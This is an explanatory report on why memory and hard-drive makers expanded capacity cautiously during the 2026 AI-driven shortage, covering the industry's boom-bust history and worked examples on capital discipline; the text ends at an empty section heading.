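# Why memory and storage makers declined to rush capacity during the 2026 AI shortage

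## What did memory and storage makers decide in January 2026?

During the 2026 memory and storage shortage, companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) bought so many memory chips, storage chips and hard drives that prices soared and other buyers could not get enough. Four US-listed suppliers, Micron, Sandisk, Western Digital and Seagate, were increasing their shipments, but by less than their customers wanted. On 11 January 2026, Wall Street Journal columnist Dan Gallagher argued that they had good reasons to increase supply slowly.

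### The products and the companies that make them

DRAM is the fast working memory that holds whatever a computer is currently using, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of Idaho make more than 90% of it, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The same three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips placed beside an AI processor. Micron's managers said in the company's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that one bit of HBM takes up as much manufacturing capacity as three bits of DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM. They expected the ratio to increase with later generations of HBM.

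NAND flash is a storage chip that keeps its data without power and is used in phones, memory cards and solid-state drives. Sandisk makes little else, and it competes with Micron, Samsung, SK Hynix, Japan's Kioxia and China's Yangtze Memory. Western Digital, which owned Sandisk until February 2025, now makes hard drives, as Seagate does. Hard drives store data on spinning magnetic disks, and both companies get most of their revenue from data centres, which buy high-capacity "nearline" drives in bulk.

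A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on silicon discs called wafers in a dust-free space called a cleanroom. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month, but customers care about bits. The yearly increase in total bits shipped is called bit growth. A maker can produce more bits by starting more wafers, which eventually requires more cleanroom space, or by converting existing lines to a newer process that fits more bits on each wafer. According to CSIS, a new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and typically takes several years to start up. Conversion is faster, and Micron expected most of its DRAM bit growth in 2026 to come from it.

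Capital expenditure is spending on buildings and equipment, and capital intensity is that spending as a share of revenue. Capital intensity is much higher for memory chips than for hard drives. Micron had capital expenditure of $13.8 billion and revenue of $37.4 billion in the year to August 2025, a capital intensity of about 37%, according to its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Seagate had capital expenditure of $105 million and revenue of $2.63 billion in the quarter to September 2025, or 4%, according to its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

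Sandisk is harder to classify because it has no flash fab of its own. According to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US regulators, all its flash wafers come from three joint ventures with Kioxia, together called Flash Ventures. They operate in eight plants in Japan. Kioxia owns the buildings and does the manufacturing, while the ventures own or lease the machines. Sandisk holds 49.9% of each venture and generally buys half of the output at cost plus a small markup. It owes half of the fixed costs regardless of how many wafers it buys. If a venture decides on an investment that its cash flow can't cover, Sandisk must fund about half of the shortfall.

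So Sandisk could not have rushed into new capacity alone. The agreements restrict it from making flash elsewhere or having another company make it, and it needed Kioxia's agreement to get more wafers from Flash Ventures. The cost terms also give Sandisk a reason to be careful, since it would still pay half the cost of any idle machines in a downcycle (a period of oversupply in which memory prices and profits fall).

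### The shortage at the turn of the year

AI systems need far more memory than ordinary devices. *The Global Memory-Chip Shortage Will Cost Us All* (Mims, 2026) reports that Nvidia's latest systems have up to 288 gigabytes of HBM for each logic chip, while a typical smartphone has 8 gigabytes of memory and a laptop has 16. Memory prices rose 50% in the last quarter of 2025, and the research firm Counterpoint projected a further rise of 40% to 50% by the end of March. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Samsung raised some server memory prices by up to 60% late in 2025. *Memory Stocks Surge as Shortage Expected to Worsen* (Gallagher, 2026) cited a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that contract prices for NAND flash would climb 30% to 35% in the first quarter of 2026. The shortage itself was modest. In WYSU's *Memory loss*, a National Public Radio report from December 2025,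 TrendForce's Avril Wu put demand for working memory at 10% above supply. That gap was enough to raise prices by half because buyers with a data centre or a phone to finish could not easily do without memory.

TrendForce expected data centres to take more than 70% of the high-end memory made in 2026. Many of the largest technology companies had bought far ahead and locked in their prices, so the shortage fell hardest on everyone else. In the worst case that the research firm IDC considered, smartphone sales would drop 5% in 2026 and personal computer sales nearly 9%. Makers of car electronics and telecoms equipment had a separate problem because they often use older types of memory that the manufacturers were abandoning. Micron had told customers in June 2025 that it would stop shipping DDR4, the generation before DDR5, within six to nine months, and then demand for conventional memory picked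 up. The industry "was caught off-guard", Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told reporters. Some firms turned to used chips, and monthly sales at one company that reclaims memory from old servers rose from about $500,000 to nearly $900,000 in a few months. Cloud companies were short of hard drives too, so they were buying more solid-state drives, which Morgan Stanley's analysts considered far less efficient in total cost of ownership.

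### The argument for going slowly

In a column of 11 January, Gallagher compared this demand with the suppliers' own investment plans. The hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) had spent $407 billion in 2025 and were expected to spend about $523 billion in 2026, a rise of more than a quarter. The suppliers were nonetheless letting their investment trail their sales. Gallagher wrote that Sandisk's capital expenditure was expected to rise 18%, while its revenue was expected to rise 44%. Seagate was keeping its capital expenditure near 4% of revenue.

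In the column, Gallagher attributed this restraint partly to the industry's past. Memory makers have repeatedly expanded in a boom and then sold into a glut, most recently in 2022–23, when they made heavy losses. The companies now said they were practicing capital discipline, which means adding capacity only when the expected returns justify it, even if customers want more. Gallagher's other reason was that AI spending might slow. A fab begun in 2026 earns nothing for its first years, so the hyperscalers' 2026 budgets were of little help in judging whether it would be profitable. Micron, for instance, planned to start building its second Idaho fab in 2026 and have it running by the end of 2028. On this reasoning, a company that builds slowly gives up some sales during the shortage but avoids owning half-empty factories if orders stop.

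The reasoning is plausible, but the comparison of spending with revenue is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because revenue in a shortage rises mainly through higher prices. In the quarter Micron reported in December 2025, its DRAM revenue grew 20% from the previous quarter. Nearly all of that growth came from higher prices, and the number of bits shipped rose only slightly. Capital spending will fall as a share of revenue at any company in this position, even one building as fast as it can.

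If Sandisk's capital expenditure grows 18% and its revenue 44%, its capital intensity drops by about 18% (1.18 divided by 1.44 is 0.82). But Futurum Group's *Sandisk Q2 FY 2026 Revenue Beats on AI Storage Demand*, an analyst note on the company's late-January results, reports that Sandisk was planning to raise its supply of bits by a percentage in the mid-to-high teens. Spending and output were therefore growing at roughly the same pace, and most of the remaining rise in revenue would come from higher prices, so the drop in capital intensity doesn't by itself point to a deliberate choice. The same note reports that Sandisk left its capital plans unchanged and made any increase conditional on multi-year commitments from customers, which does point to one.

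Seagate's steady 4% can mislead in the opposite direction, by making growing capital expenditure look flat. Its revenue in the quarter to December 2025 was 22% higher than a year earlier, so holding capital expenditure at 4% of revenue would mean raising it by 22% as well.

### Micron's plans and the column's claim about Seagate

That may be how Seagate came to be an exception in the column, where Gallagher wrote that it was the only one of the four companies planning a substantial increase in capital expenditure. The claim does not fit Micron's own guidance. On 17 December 2025, more than three weeks before the column appeared, Micron raised its planned capital expenditure for the fiscal year to August 2026 from $18 billion to about $20 billion. Against the $13.8 billion of the year before, that is an increase of 45%. The $2 billion that Micron added in December alone was more than four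 times what Seagate would spend in a whole year at the rate of its last two quarters. (Micron went higher again in March, to more than $25 billion, as reported in Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026).)

Measured against revenue, neither Micron nor Seagate was stepping up its investment, so the contrast between them disappears. Micron had forecast revenue of $18.7 billion for its second fiscal quarter. Even if revenue rose no further that fiscal year, $20 billion of spending would be about 29% of the annual total, down from 37%. Seagate's spending stayed flat as a share of revenue.

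Micron's guidance shows that it was expanding slowly only in comparison with what customers were asking for in the winter of 2025–26. It was ordering equipment earlier and installing it faster, mostly to get more HBM and more chips from its newest DRAM process during 2026. It had moved up the first wafers from its first Idaho fab from the second half of 2027 to the middle of that year. It was also adding cleanroom space in Hiroshima and building a plant in Singapore to package HBM. It expected to ship about 20% more bits of both DRAM and NAND in 2026, which matched its forecast for the industry as a whole. That was above the mid-teens medium-term growth in demand it had predicted three months earlier, but the company still said it was "disappointed" that it could not meet its customers' demand.

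On 16 January, Micron broke ground in Onondaga County, New York, where it plans to spend $100 billion on several fabs over 20 years. Just after the ceremony, its head of operations, Manish Bhatia, called the shortage "really unprecedented", according to Bloomberg's *Micron Says AI-Driven Memory Crunch Is ‘Unprecedented’* (2026). The groundbreaking is good evidence that Micron was still building, but poor evidence that it was rushing. Micron had been working through the site's environmental studies the previous September, before the sharpest price rises, and it expected the first New York fab to supply chips only in 2030 and beyond.

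Hard-drive makers came closest to refusing to expand. Western Digital's chief executive, Irving Tan, told analysts on 30 October 2025 that the company was "not adding any unit capacity", according to AlphaStreet's *Western Digital Corporation (WDC) Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Seagate's Dave Mosley had said much the same two days earlier. He repeated it on 27 January, in Seagate's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), even though customers had by then reserved all of the company's nearline capacity through the end of 2026.

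The table sets out the four companies' plans as they stood that month.

| Company | Capital expenditure | Share of revenue | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | About $20 billion in fiscal 2026, up from $13.8 billion | 37% in fiscal 2025 | About 20% more bits in 2026 |
| Sandisk | Expected rise of 18% | Falling, with revenue expected to rise 44% | Bits up by a percentage in the mid-to-high teens |
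| Western Digital | $73 million in the quarter to September 2025 | 2.6% | No added capacity to build drives; more terabytes per drive |
| Seagate | $116 million in the quarter to December 2025 | 4.1% | No increase in the number of drives; more terabytes per drive |

Western Digital and Seagate declined to make more drives, but they still supplied more storage by fitting more data onto each one. Western Digital shipped 23% more exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes) in the September quarter than a year before, and Seagate shipped 26% more in the December quarter while its capacity to build drives stayed roughly flat. Both were therefore increasing supply at least as fast as Micron, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

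### The two largest memory makers

The column covered four companies but left out Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest memory makers. The omission matters most for DRAM, where prices had risen sharply. Three companies dominate that market, and the column covered only Micron, the one whose plans fit its thesis least well.

Both Korean companies were expanding. Samsung had slowed construction of a new memory factory about two years earlier, when demand was weak. In late 2025 it sped up the project and began adding capacity inside its existing plants, as Mims reported. SK Hynix said in October that it had sold its entire output for 2026, and it announced very large investments in new factories, which it expected to pay for out of record revenue. By January 2026, all three big DRAM makers were putting more money into capacity. Gallagher's description fits the hard-drive companies well and Sandisk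 fairly well, but it fits the DRAM makers, which have the largest factories, poorly.

Little of this money could relieve the shortage soon. Wu expected almost none of the new DRAM capacity to start up before 2027, and did not expect it to make a meaningful difference to supply before 2028. The wafers produced in January 2026 came from investments made three or four years earlier, and Wu thought the makers would run out of room to expand in their existing buildings by the end of 2026. This makes it hard to tell from the January plans alone whether a company had chosen to go slowly or could go no faster. Micron's managers gave investors both explanations on the same December call, promising to remain "disciplined" with capital expenditure and reporting that the wait for new cleanrooms was getting longer around the world.

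## Why does the memory business swing between shortage and glut?

The booms and gluts that Gallagher had in mind go back to the early 1980s. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street thinks memory is AI’s golden ticket*, interviewed Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s and expects the 2026 boom to end like the others. Shih says companies race to add capacity while prices are high, the new capacity all arrives at the same time, and prices crash. Investors have long paid less for a dollar of memory profit than for a dollar of most other profits because memory earnings are so hard to predict (Fortune, 2026).

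### What drives the cycle

Most memory chips are interchangeable because manufacturers follow common standards. A laptop maker can replace Samsung's DDR5 with Micron's without its customers noticing, so suppliers compete mainly on price. If one supplier discounts its unsold chips, the others have to match the discount or lose the order. HBM is a partial exception because the designer of an AI processor tests and approves each supplier's stacks before buying them.

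A memory maker also spends most of its money before it sells any chips. Micron's *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023) reports depreciation and amortization of $7.8 billion for the year to August 2023, half the company's revenue. Depreciation spreads the price of a machine over its working life, but the company has already paid for it, whether it runs or not. Processing one more wafer costs much less, mainly for silicon, chemicals and electricity. Output therefore tends to stay high well after profits have gone, because a maker can lose money on paper and still take in more cash by running its fab than by stopping it. In the quarter to early December 2022, for example, Micron had an operating loss of $65 million but earned $1.8 billion before depreciation and similar charges, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022).

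Buyers don't adjust quickly either. A phone maker, for instance, decides how much memory a model will have months before launch, so cheap memory doesn't lead to devices with more of it until the next year's designs. In the short run, the price has to move a long way before buyers want noticeably more or less. In the extreme case of the 2026 shortage, DRAM prices rose about 660% in the year to June, according to Bernstein Research data cited in Axios' *Why the memory chip boom is a problem* (2026).

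New supply could bring prices down, but a new fab takes years to start producing chips. Companies that start building during a boom are responding to prices that may have fallen by the time they have chips to sell. Because they all see the same prices, they tend to build at the same time. In May 2026, Roytburg reported that new fabs from Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Kioxia would reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 at the earliest.

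Customers widen the swings by changing how much stock they keep. Suppose a computer maker uses 100 chips a month and keeps two months' supply, 200 chips, in its warehouse. Fearing a shortage, it decides to hold four months' supply and builds up to that over half a year by ordering about 133 chips a month. Later the fear passes and its own sales slip by 10%, so it uses 90 chips a month and wants only 180 in the warehouse. While it works through the surplus over the next half-year, it orders about 53 chips a month, a 60% drop in orders after a 10% drop in sales. A chip maker that sees only the orders can easily mistake the stockpiling for growth.

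### A worked example

Economists use a simple model called the cobweb model to describe an industry in which supply responds late to price. They first used it in the 1930s to explain swings in farm prices, and its name comes from the shape that prices and quantities trace on a supply-and-demand graph.

Suppose a unit of memory costs $100 to make, including its share of the factory, and buyers want 100 units a year at that price. Makers have capacity for 100 units a year and always use all of it. In year 1, a new use for memory permanently raises demand at $100 to 110 units. Each unit of shortage adds $5 to the price, and each unit of surplus subtracts $5. A shortage of about 10% therefore raises the price by half, which is roughly what happened at the end of 2025.

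Makers look at each year's price and assume it will last. For every $5 by which it exceeds $100, they order one unit of new capacity, which arrives two years later. When the price is below $100 they cut capacity at the same rate and with the same delay. In symbols, with Q for capacity, P for price and t for the year:

P(t) = 100 + 5 × (110 − Q(t))

Q(t+2) = Q(t+1) + (P(t) − 100) ÷ 5

| Year | Capacity | Price | Industry revenue | Change ordered, arriving two years later |
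|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $150 | $15,000 | +10 |
| 2 | 100 | $150 | $15,000 | +10 |
| 3 | 110 | $100 | $11,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 120 | $50 | $6,000 | −10 |
| 5 | 120 | $50 | $6,000 | −10 |
| 6 | 110 | $100 | $11,000 | 0 |
| 7 | 100 | $150 | $15,000 | +10 |

The makers order too much in year 2. They have already ordered the 10 units that the market needs, but none of it has arrived and the price is still $150, so they order 10 more. The first batch ends the shortage in year 3. The second arrives in year 4 and leaves capacity 9% above what buyers want at $100, so the price halves. The makers are now selling 20% more memory than in year 1 for 60% less revenue. They then cut back too far, and by year 7 the shortage has returned.

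The industry loses money over years 1 to 6. It earns $10,000 in the two good years and loses $12,000 in the two bad ones. The losses are larger because it has more units to sell when the price is low.

A smaller response prolongs the shortage but makes the slump that follows milder. If makers order one unit for every $10 instead of every $5, the price is still $125 in year 3 and returns to $100 only in year 4, so buyers face an extra year of shortage. But the price then falls only as low as $87.50, and the industry makes about $9,000 over eight years. No single maker can produce this milder cycle alone, since its rivals may go on ordering as before.

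The example exaggerates in some ways. Demand for memory normally grows every year, so makers seldom have to shut factories to reduce a surplus. They can stop adding capacity and let demand catch up. They can also idle machines within months rather than two years. Managers who have lived through several slumps don't assume that today's price will last. But they can't know how much their rivals have ordered, or what customers will want when the capacity arrives.

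### How the slumps left three DRAM makers

Intel sold the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970. In the early 1980s Japanese companies such as NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba built large, efficient factories, and American makers also expanded to serve the new market for personal computers. Computer sales then disappointed, and in 1985 DRAM prices collapsed. Intel, by then a minor supplier, left the business that year to concentrate on processors. It made a net loss of $173 million in 1986. Most other American makers left too. Micron, then a small company in Idaho, laid off about half its staff but survived.

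The next shortage arrived within three years, and in 1988 it disrupted the supply of Nintendo's game cartridges (Smith, 2026, *Hazy Memory*). Samsung, which had entered the DRAM business in 1983, did very well because it had kept building at a loss through the slump and had chips to sell when prices recovered. Building in a slump can be the better strategy for a company that can afford the losses.

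Around 20 companies still made DRAM in the mid-1990s. Each later slump removed some of them, often through a merger. Micron bought Texas Instruments' memory business in 1998. Hyundai's chip company took over LG's in 1999 and became Hynix. NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM operations into what became Elpida. Worldwide DRAM revenue fell about 60% in 2001, and Hynix survived only because its creditors rescued it.

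The price war of 2007–09 began after memory makers greatly overestimated how many computers people would buy because of Microsoft's Windows Vista, which came out in January 2007 and needed far more memory than its predecessor. Korean, Taiwanese, Japanese and German companies had all expanded to meet the expected demand. Prices fell steeply in 2007, but the companies kept producing, each hoping that a weaker rival would give up first. The financial crisis then cut demand further and made it hard to borrow. Micron lost $1.6 billion in its 2008 fiscal year and $1.8 billion in 2009. Qimonda, which the German chip maker Infineon had spun off in 2006, filed for insolvency in January 2009. A €325 million rescue package had been announced a month earlier but never took effect.

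Elpida, the last large Japanese DRAM maker, got through that slump with government help, but then computer memory prices fell again just as a strong yen was raising its costs relative to those of its Korean rivals. It filed for bankruptcy protection in February 2012 with debts of ¥448 billion (about $5.5 billion). Micron bought it the next year for about ¥200 billion and got the Hiroshima plant where Micron was adding cleanroom space in January 2026. The plant kept making DRAM, so Elpida's failure took very little capacity off the market, but it left one fewer company deciding how much to build.

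That left Samsung, SK Hynix (the SK group had taken control of Hynix in 2012) and Micron with nearly the whole market. Having so few makers has led to price-fixing cases, but it also gave investors a reason to think the cycle would become milder. The 2018–19 downturn seemed to support this view. Cloud companies had bought heavily in 2017 and 2018 and then used up their inventories instead of buying more, and prices dropped sharply. SK Hynix's operating profit fell 87%, from 20.8 trillion won in 2018 to 2.71 trillion won in 2019, according to the company announcement carried by TechPowerUp, but its operating margin was still 10%. Samsung's chip division and Micron also had full-year operating profits, though all three made operating losses in the next slump.

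Hard-drive makers consolidated in a similar way. Dozens of companies made drives in the 1980s, but takeovers had reduced them to a handful by 2010. Seagate bought Maxtor in 2006 and Samsung's drive business in 2011. In 2012 Western Digital bought Hitachi's drive business, which included IBM's old operation. The only other remaining maker is Toshiba, which bought Fujitsu's drive business in 2009. Hard-drive makers have low capital intensity, so idle capacity hurts them less than it hurts memory makers. But they depend on a few cloud customers, who build up and run down stocks just as memory buyers do.

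### The 2022–23 downcycle

The managers setting investment plans in January 2026 had been through a severe slump three years earlier. In December 2022, Micron called the mismatch between supply and demand in both DRAM and NAND the worst in 13 years.

The downturn began with a drop in demand, after people had bought large numbers of computers, phones and other devices during the pandemic. Micron estimated that personal computer sales would fall by a high-teens percentage in 2022 and smartphone sales by 10%. Customers were also running down the large stocks they had built up. In December, Micron blamed weak economies as well, particularly in Europe and China.

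Supply, meanwhile, grew at close to the long-term trend in demand, which Micron put in the mid-teens in percentage terms for DRAM and the low-to-mid 20s for NAND. The company expected demand, measured in bits, to grow by only a low-to-mid single-digit percentage for both in 2022. If supply and demand had been in balance at the end of 2021, a year of growth at these rates would have produced a surplus of roughly a tenth in DRAM and nearly a fifth in NAND.

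The 2022 glut differs from the one in the cobweb example, where makers overreact to a high price. In 2022 makers were expanding at roughly the pace that long-run demand seemed to justify, but demand stopped growing for a year. The kind of capital discipline that companies professed in 2026 would have helped only if makers had held back well before demand weakened.

In the quarter to early December 2022, Micron's DRAM and NAND prices each dropped by a little over 20% from the previous quarter. DRAM shipments also fell by about 25% as customers bought fewer chips, and the company's revenue fell by 39%. The following spring, DRAM prices were still falling by about 10% a quarter and NAND prices by a mid-teens percentage, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023).

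In the year to August 2023, Micron's revenue halved, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion, mostly because prices fell. The cost of the goods it sold barely changed, at about $17 billion, so profit fell by almost as much as revenue. In the worst quarter, the company made an operating loss of 56 cents for every dollar of sales.

The table gives the operating results of the main companies.

| Company | Financial year | Operating result | Year before |
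|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | To August 2023 | Loss of $5.7 billion | Profit of $9.7 billion |
| SK Hynix | 2023 | Loss of 7.73 trillion won (about $6 billion) | Profit of 6.81 trillion won |
| Samsung's chip division | 2023 | Loss of 14.88 trillion won (about $11 billion) | Profit of about 23.8 trillion won |
| Western Digital | To June 2023 | Loss of about $1.3 billion | Profit of about $2.4 billion |
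| Seagate | To June 2023 | Loss of about $0.3 billion | Profit of about $2.0 billion |

These figures aren't fully comparable. NECN reported Samsung's loss as a record for its semiconductor business, but that business also makes processors, image sensors and chips that other companies design, so the result for memory alone was different. Western Digital's loss covers both hard drives and flash, since it still owned Sandisk. Seagate's loss is the most misleading, because about $300 million of it was a penalty it agreed to pay the US government for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei in breach of export rules. Without the penalty, Seagate would have come close to breaking even in a year when its revenue fell by more than a third. Hard-drive makers' profits fell sharply, but their losses were much smaller than those on memory chips.

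Micron responded by lowering its planned capital expenditure for the fiscal year to between $7 billion and $7.5 billion, down from $12 billion the year before, and it cut spending on chip-making machines by more than half. It reduced the number of wafers it started by about 20%, and by June 2023 the cut was close to 30%. It also slowed the move to newer processes, which would have put more bits on each wafer. The company cut executives' pay, suspended bonuses and planned to shrink its workforce by about 10%.

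Others did much the same. Kioxia reduced wafer starts by about 30% from October 2022, SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half, and Seagate eliminated about 3,000 jobs. Samsung waited longest, announcing a cut in memory production in April 2023, after its chip division had lost 4.6 trillion won in one quarter.

Samsung had reason to delay. A company that cuts production bears the cost alone, while every maker benefits from the higher price, so each would rather its competitors did the cutting. Micron estimated in December 2022 that its own cut would add about $460 million to its costs that fiscal year, because the same machines and buildings would produce fewer chips. Unsold chips eventually forced makers to cut. At the end of that quarter, Micron had enough stock to last 214 days, compared with the level of around 120 days it considered normal in mid-2023.

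Once everyone had cut production, the market recovered fairly quickly. In June 2023 Micron expected the industry to produce fewer bits of both DRAM and NAND that year than in 2022, a very unusual decline in a business where output normally grows by double digits. Samsung's chip division reduced its loss by more than 1.5 trillion won between the third and fourth quarters of 2023, and its DRAM business was profitable again by the fourth. Asia Business Daily's *Annual Operating Profit 6.5 Trillion KRW · Revenue 258.9 Trillion KRW* attributes part of the division's improvement to the production cuts. SK hynix also returned to profit in the fourth quarter, after four straight quarterly losses, helped by a more than fivefold increase in annual sales of its HBM3 memory for AI systems (SK hynix, 2024).

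The companies remained cautious about spending during the recovery. SK Hynix planned to minimize any increase in capital expenditure in 2024. Micron had said in June 2023 that it would keep wafer starts down well into 2024 and buy fewer machines in fiscal 2024 than in fiscal 2023.

### Did the slump stop Micron from investing?

If the makers cut investment in 2023, and wafers produced in early 2026 came from investments made three or four years earlier, then the slump helped cause the shortage. Micron made this argument in the summer of 2026 and added that some of its customers shared the blame.

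On 24 June 2026 Micron reported gross margins of more than 80%. That evening its chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been unable to invest during the last downturn, partly because certain customers had taken advantage of it to pay very low prices. "A lot of the industry investments got shut down in 2023," he said, as quoted by Gruber (2026). Sadana said Micron had warned "a couple of the customers" at the time that bargaining so aggressively was not constructive. He did not name them, but many readers assumed he meant Apple, which raised its computer prices the next day and blamed the cost of memory.

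Micron's accounts for the year to August 2023 support part of this. Its operations generated $1.6 billion in cash, but it spent $7.7 billion on buildings and equipment. It covered the gap mainly by borrowing, and its long-term debt rose from $6.8 billion to $13.1 billion. Weak cash flow and rising debt give a company good reason to postpone a factory.

But Micron had the money to spend more, although doing so would have been risky and might have endangered its credit rating. The $7.7 billion in capital spending was 49% of its revenue, up from 39% the year before. The company also paid $504 million in dividends and spent $425 million on share buybacks before suspending them partway through the year. It finished the year with $10.5 billion in cash and investments. When it announced the cuts in December 2022, it presented them as a decision, saying that it was "exercising supply discipline".

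Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, gave a milder version six days later in a CNBC television interview. According to 金融界's *美光CEO发声“甩锅* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, Mehrotra said that prices had fallen to a third of their former level in 2023 and that the losses had left most of the industry without the money to build. He said Micron had kept investing, though much less than the year before. Sohail (2026), in *Micron CEO Takes Another Jab At Apple in Latest Interview*, reports that Mehrotra put the amount at $10 billion. Micron spent $7.0 billion on buildings and equipment that year, after contributions from governments and other partners, and $3.1 billion on research and development, so his figure roughly matches the total if he was including research.

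Samsung is a useful comparison because it had other sources of income. Its chip division lost far more than Micron did, but the company as a whole made an operating profit of 6.57 trillion won in 2023. Samsung (2024) put that year's capital expenditure in the chip division at 48.4 trillion won, about the same as in 2022, and some of it went on infrastructure at its big memory site in Pyeongtaek and on extra capacity for HBM and DDR5. Yet Samsung also slowed construction of a new memory factory around this time, although it could have afforded to continue. Weak demand seems to explain that better than a lack of cash, and it probably explains a good part of Micron's caution too.

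Critics were unimpressed by Micron's complaint. John Gruber, who writes about Apple, said sarcastically that he was sure the 80% margins would last and that the jabs at Apple would never hurt Micron. Smith accepted that low prices discourage investment but called this "a convenient answer".

Culpium's *Inside Apple's Chipflation Dilemma* (2026) gives the most detailed reply. It argues that Apple can pressure suppliers of screens or batteries because it is often their largest customer, but it is nowhere near the largest buyer of DRAM. Apple sells about a fifth of the world's smartphones, and data centres and other makers' computers also use enormous amounts of memory, so Apple couldn't have held down Micron's investment if the market as a whole had wanted more chips. Culpium also calls it "nonsensical" to blame the slump for the shortage, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and AI's effect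 on memory demand was already clear by May 2023.

The point about Apple is convincing, because customers can demand very low prices only when some supplier has chips it can't sell, and in 2023 every supplier did. Hard bargaining was a result of the glut, and at most it pushed prices somewhat lower for a while. Some buyers even helped to clear the surplus. In June 2023 Micron noted that customers were buying extra memory at prices they didn't expect to last.

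Culpium's argument about AI is weaker because it relies on hindsight about how large the demand would become. In June 2023, Micron told investors that an AI server used six to eight times as much DRAM as an ordinary one, that demand for HBM was very strong, and that overall AI demand was running ahead of its forecasts. But in the same remarks it lowered its forecast for growth in total DRAM demand in 2023, from about 10% six months earlier to a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, because weaker forecasts for computers, phones and ordinary servers outweighed the stronger demand from AI. A company looking at its total order book in mid-2023 had little reason to build a factory for immediate needs.

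A new factory wouldn't have served immediate needs, though, and Micron was fairly optimistic about later years. In those June remarks it predicted a record memory market in 2025. It still cut its equipment orders for fiscal 2024, preferring to clear the existing surplus first. Shih told Roytburg about a conversation around that time with an executive at an unprofitable memory maker, who was waiting for the right point in the cycle to start a new fab. Shih thought the right time to start was then.

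## When does it pay to build less than customers want?

By the winter of 2025–26 the slump was long over and customers wanted more chips, but a fab begun then would open in about 2028, and nobody could predict what the market would be like by then. Whether a company was sensible to hold back depends on how the profit it would miss if the boom lasted compares with the loss it would avoid if the boom ended, and on what its rivals do.

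### How to measure capital discipline

Samsung told investors at a Morgan Stanley event in November 2025 that it was putting long-term profitability ahead of rapid expansion, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025). A Samsung representative quoted by PC Gamer said the company would "minimize the risk of oversupply" by balancing demand and pricing when deciding its capital spending.

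Investors often judge discipline by capital intensity, the share of revenue a company spends on capital projects. SK Hynix, for example, told them its share would be about 30% in 2026, while Seagate's has held steady at 4%. But a fixed share lets spending rise as fast as revenue, so it restrains a company least in a boom.

Another test is to compare a company's planned bit growth with the expected growth in demand. In an ordinary year, a maker that plans 15% more bits for a market growing by 20% is clearly holding back. The test works badly in a shortage, because the industry can't ship more than it makes. Micron expected supply to limit the whole industry's shipments in 2026, so its plan to grow in line with the industry is little evidence of how much demand it was leaving unmet.

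Unfilled orders probably overstate the shortage, because customers who expect to receive only part of an order tend to ask for more than they need. TrendForce reported that Samsung could fill only about 70% of its DRAM orders, so orders were about 43% higher than deliveries. Around the same time, Avril Wu put the gap between demand and supply in the whole market at 10%. Over-ordering probably explains much of the difference.

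Return on invested capital is the measure closest to the definition of discipline. It is a company's operating profit after tax, divided by the money that lenders and shareholders have put into the business. A disciplined company builds only if it expects this return to exceed what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. The reported figure can be misleading because it covers old factories as well as new ones and rises in any shortage. The decision to build should depend on the return on the next factory. Micron promised "disciplined" investment in December 2025 but set no target for this return in its prepared remarks.

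### A worked example

Suppose a memory company can choose between two plans. The small expansion converts its existing lines to a newer process, which costs $5 billion. The large expansion includes the same conversion and adds a new fab for $20 billion, the top of the range that CSIS gives. The example makes these assumptions:

- After the conversion, the company sells $40 billion of memory a year if demand stays strong. The conversion accounts for $4 billion of this.
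- The fab would add another quarter to output, worth $10 billion a year.
- In a slump, prices halve and so does all of this revenue. The slump lasts as long as the investment does.
- The fab costs $3 billion a year to run in either case. The conversion adds no running costs, since the company processes the same number of wafers.
- Both investments earn money for five years and are then worth nothing.
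- The company pays at the start, and the example ignores interest and tax.
- The company's output doesn't affect the price, and its rivals' plans don't depend on its own.
- The company cares only about its average result and isn't otherwise afraid of risk.

If demand stays strong, the fab brings in $7 billion a year after running costs, or $35 billion in all, for a profit of $15 billion. In a slump it brings in $2 billion a year and loses $10 billion overall. The conversion makes $15 billion in strong demand and $5 billion in a slump.

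| Choice | Strong demand | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Small expansion (conversion only) | +$15 billion | +$5 billion |
| Large expansion (conversion and new fab) | +$30 billion | −$5 billion |

If p is the probability of a slump, the two plans have the same average result when

15(1 − p) + 5p = 30(1 − p) − 5p

which gives p = 0.6. Restraint is the better choice only if the company thinks a slump is more than 60% likely. In general, the break-even probability is G ÷ (G + L), where G is what the fab gains in strong demand and L is what it loses in a slump.

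That condition is hard to meet, and a shorter slump would make it harder. If prices halved for only two of the five years, the fab would still make $5 billion. Interest makes the condition easier to meet. If the company needs a return of 5% a year and the fab's first income arrives four years after the company pays for it, the break-even probability drops to 33%. At 10% a year, the fab breaks even only if strong demand is certain.

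Industry forecasts in 2026 gave some support both to a lasting boom and to an earlier slowdown. Zuhair reported in *Memory Suppliers Are Actually Worried the Demand Boom Won’t Last ‘Too Long’* that Samsung expected the boom to fade by 2028, about when a fab begun in early 2026 would open. Lee (2026) reported in *Musk's criticism of Samsung, SK's memory chip pricing runs counter to market* that the memory analyst Jim Handy thought in October that the shortage could last until 2029 if AI investment continued, but that a slowdown in spending could weaken the market.

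### The value of waiting

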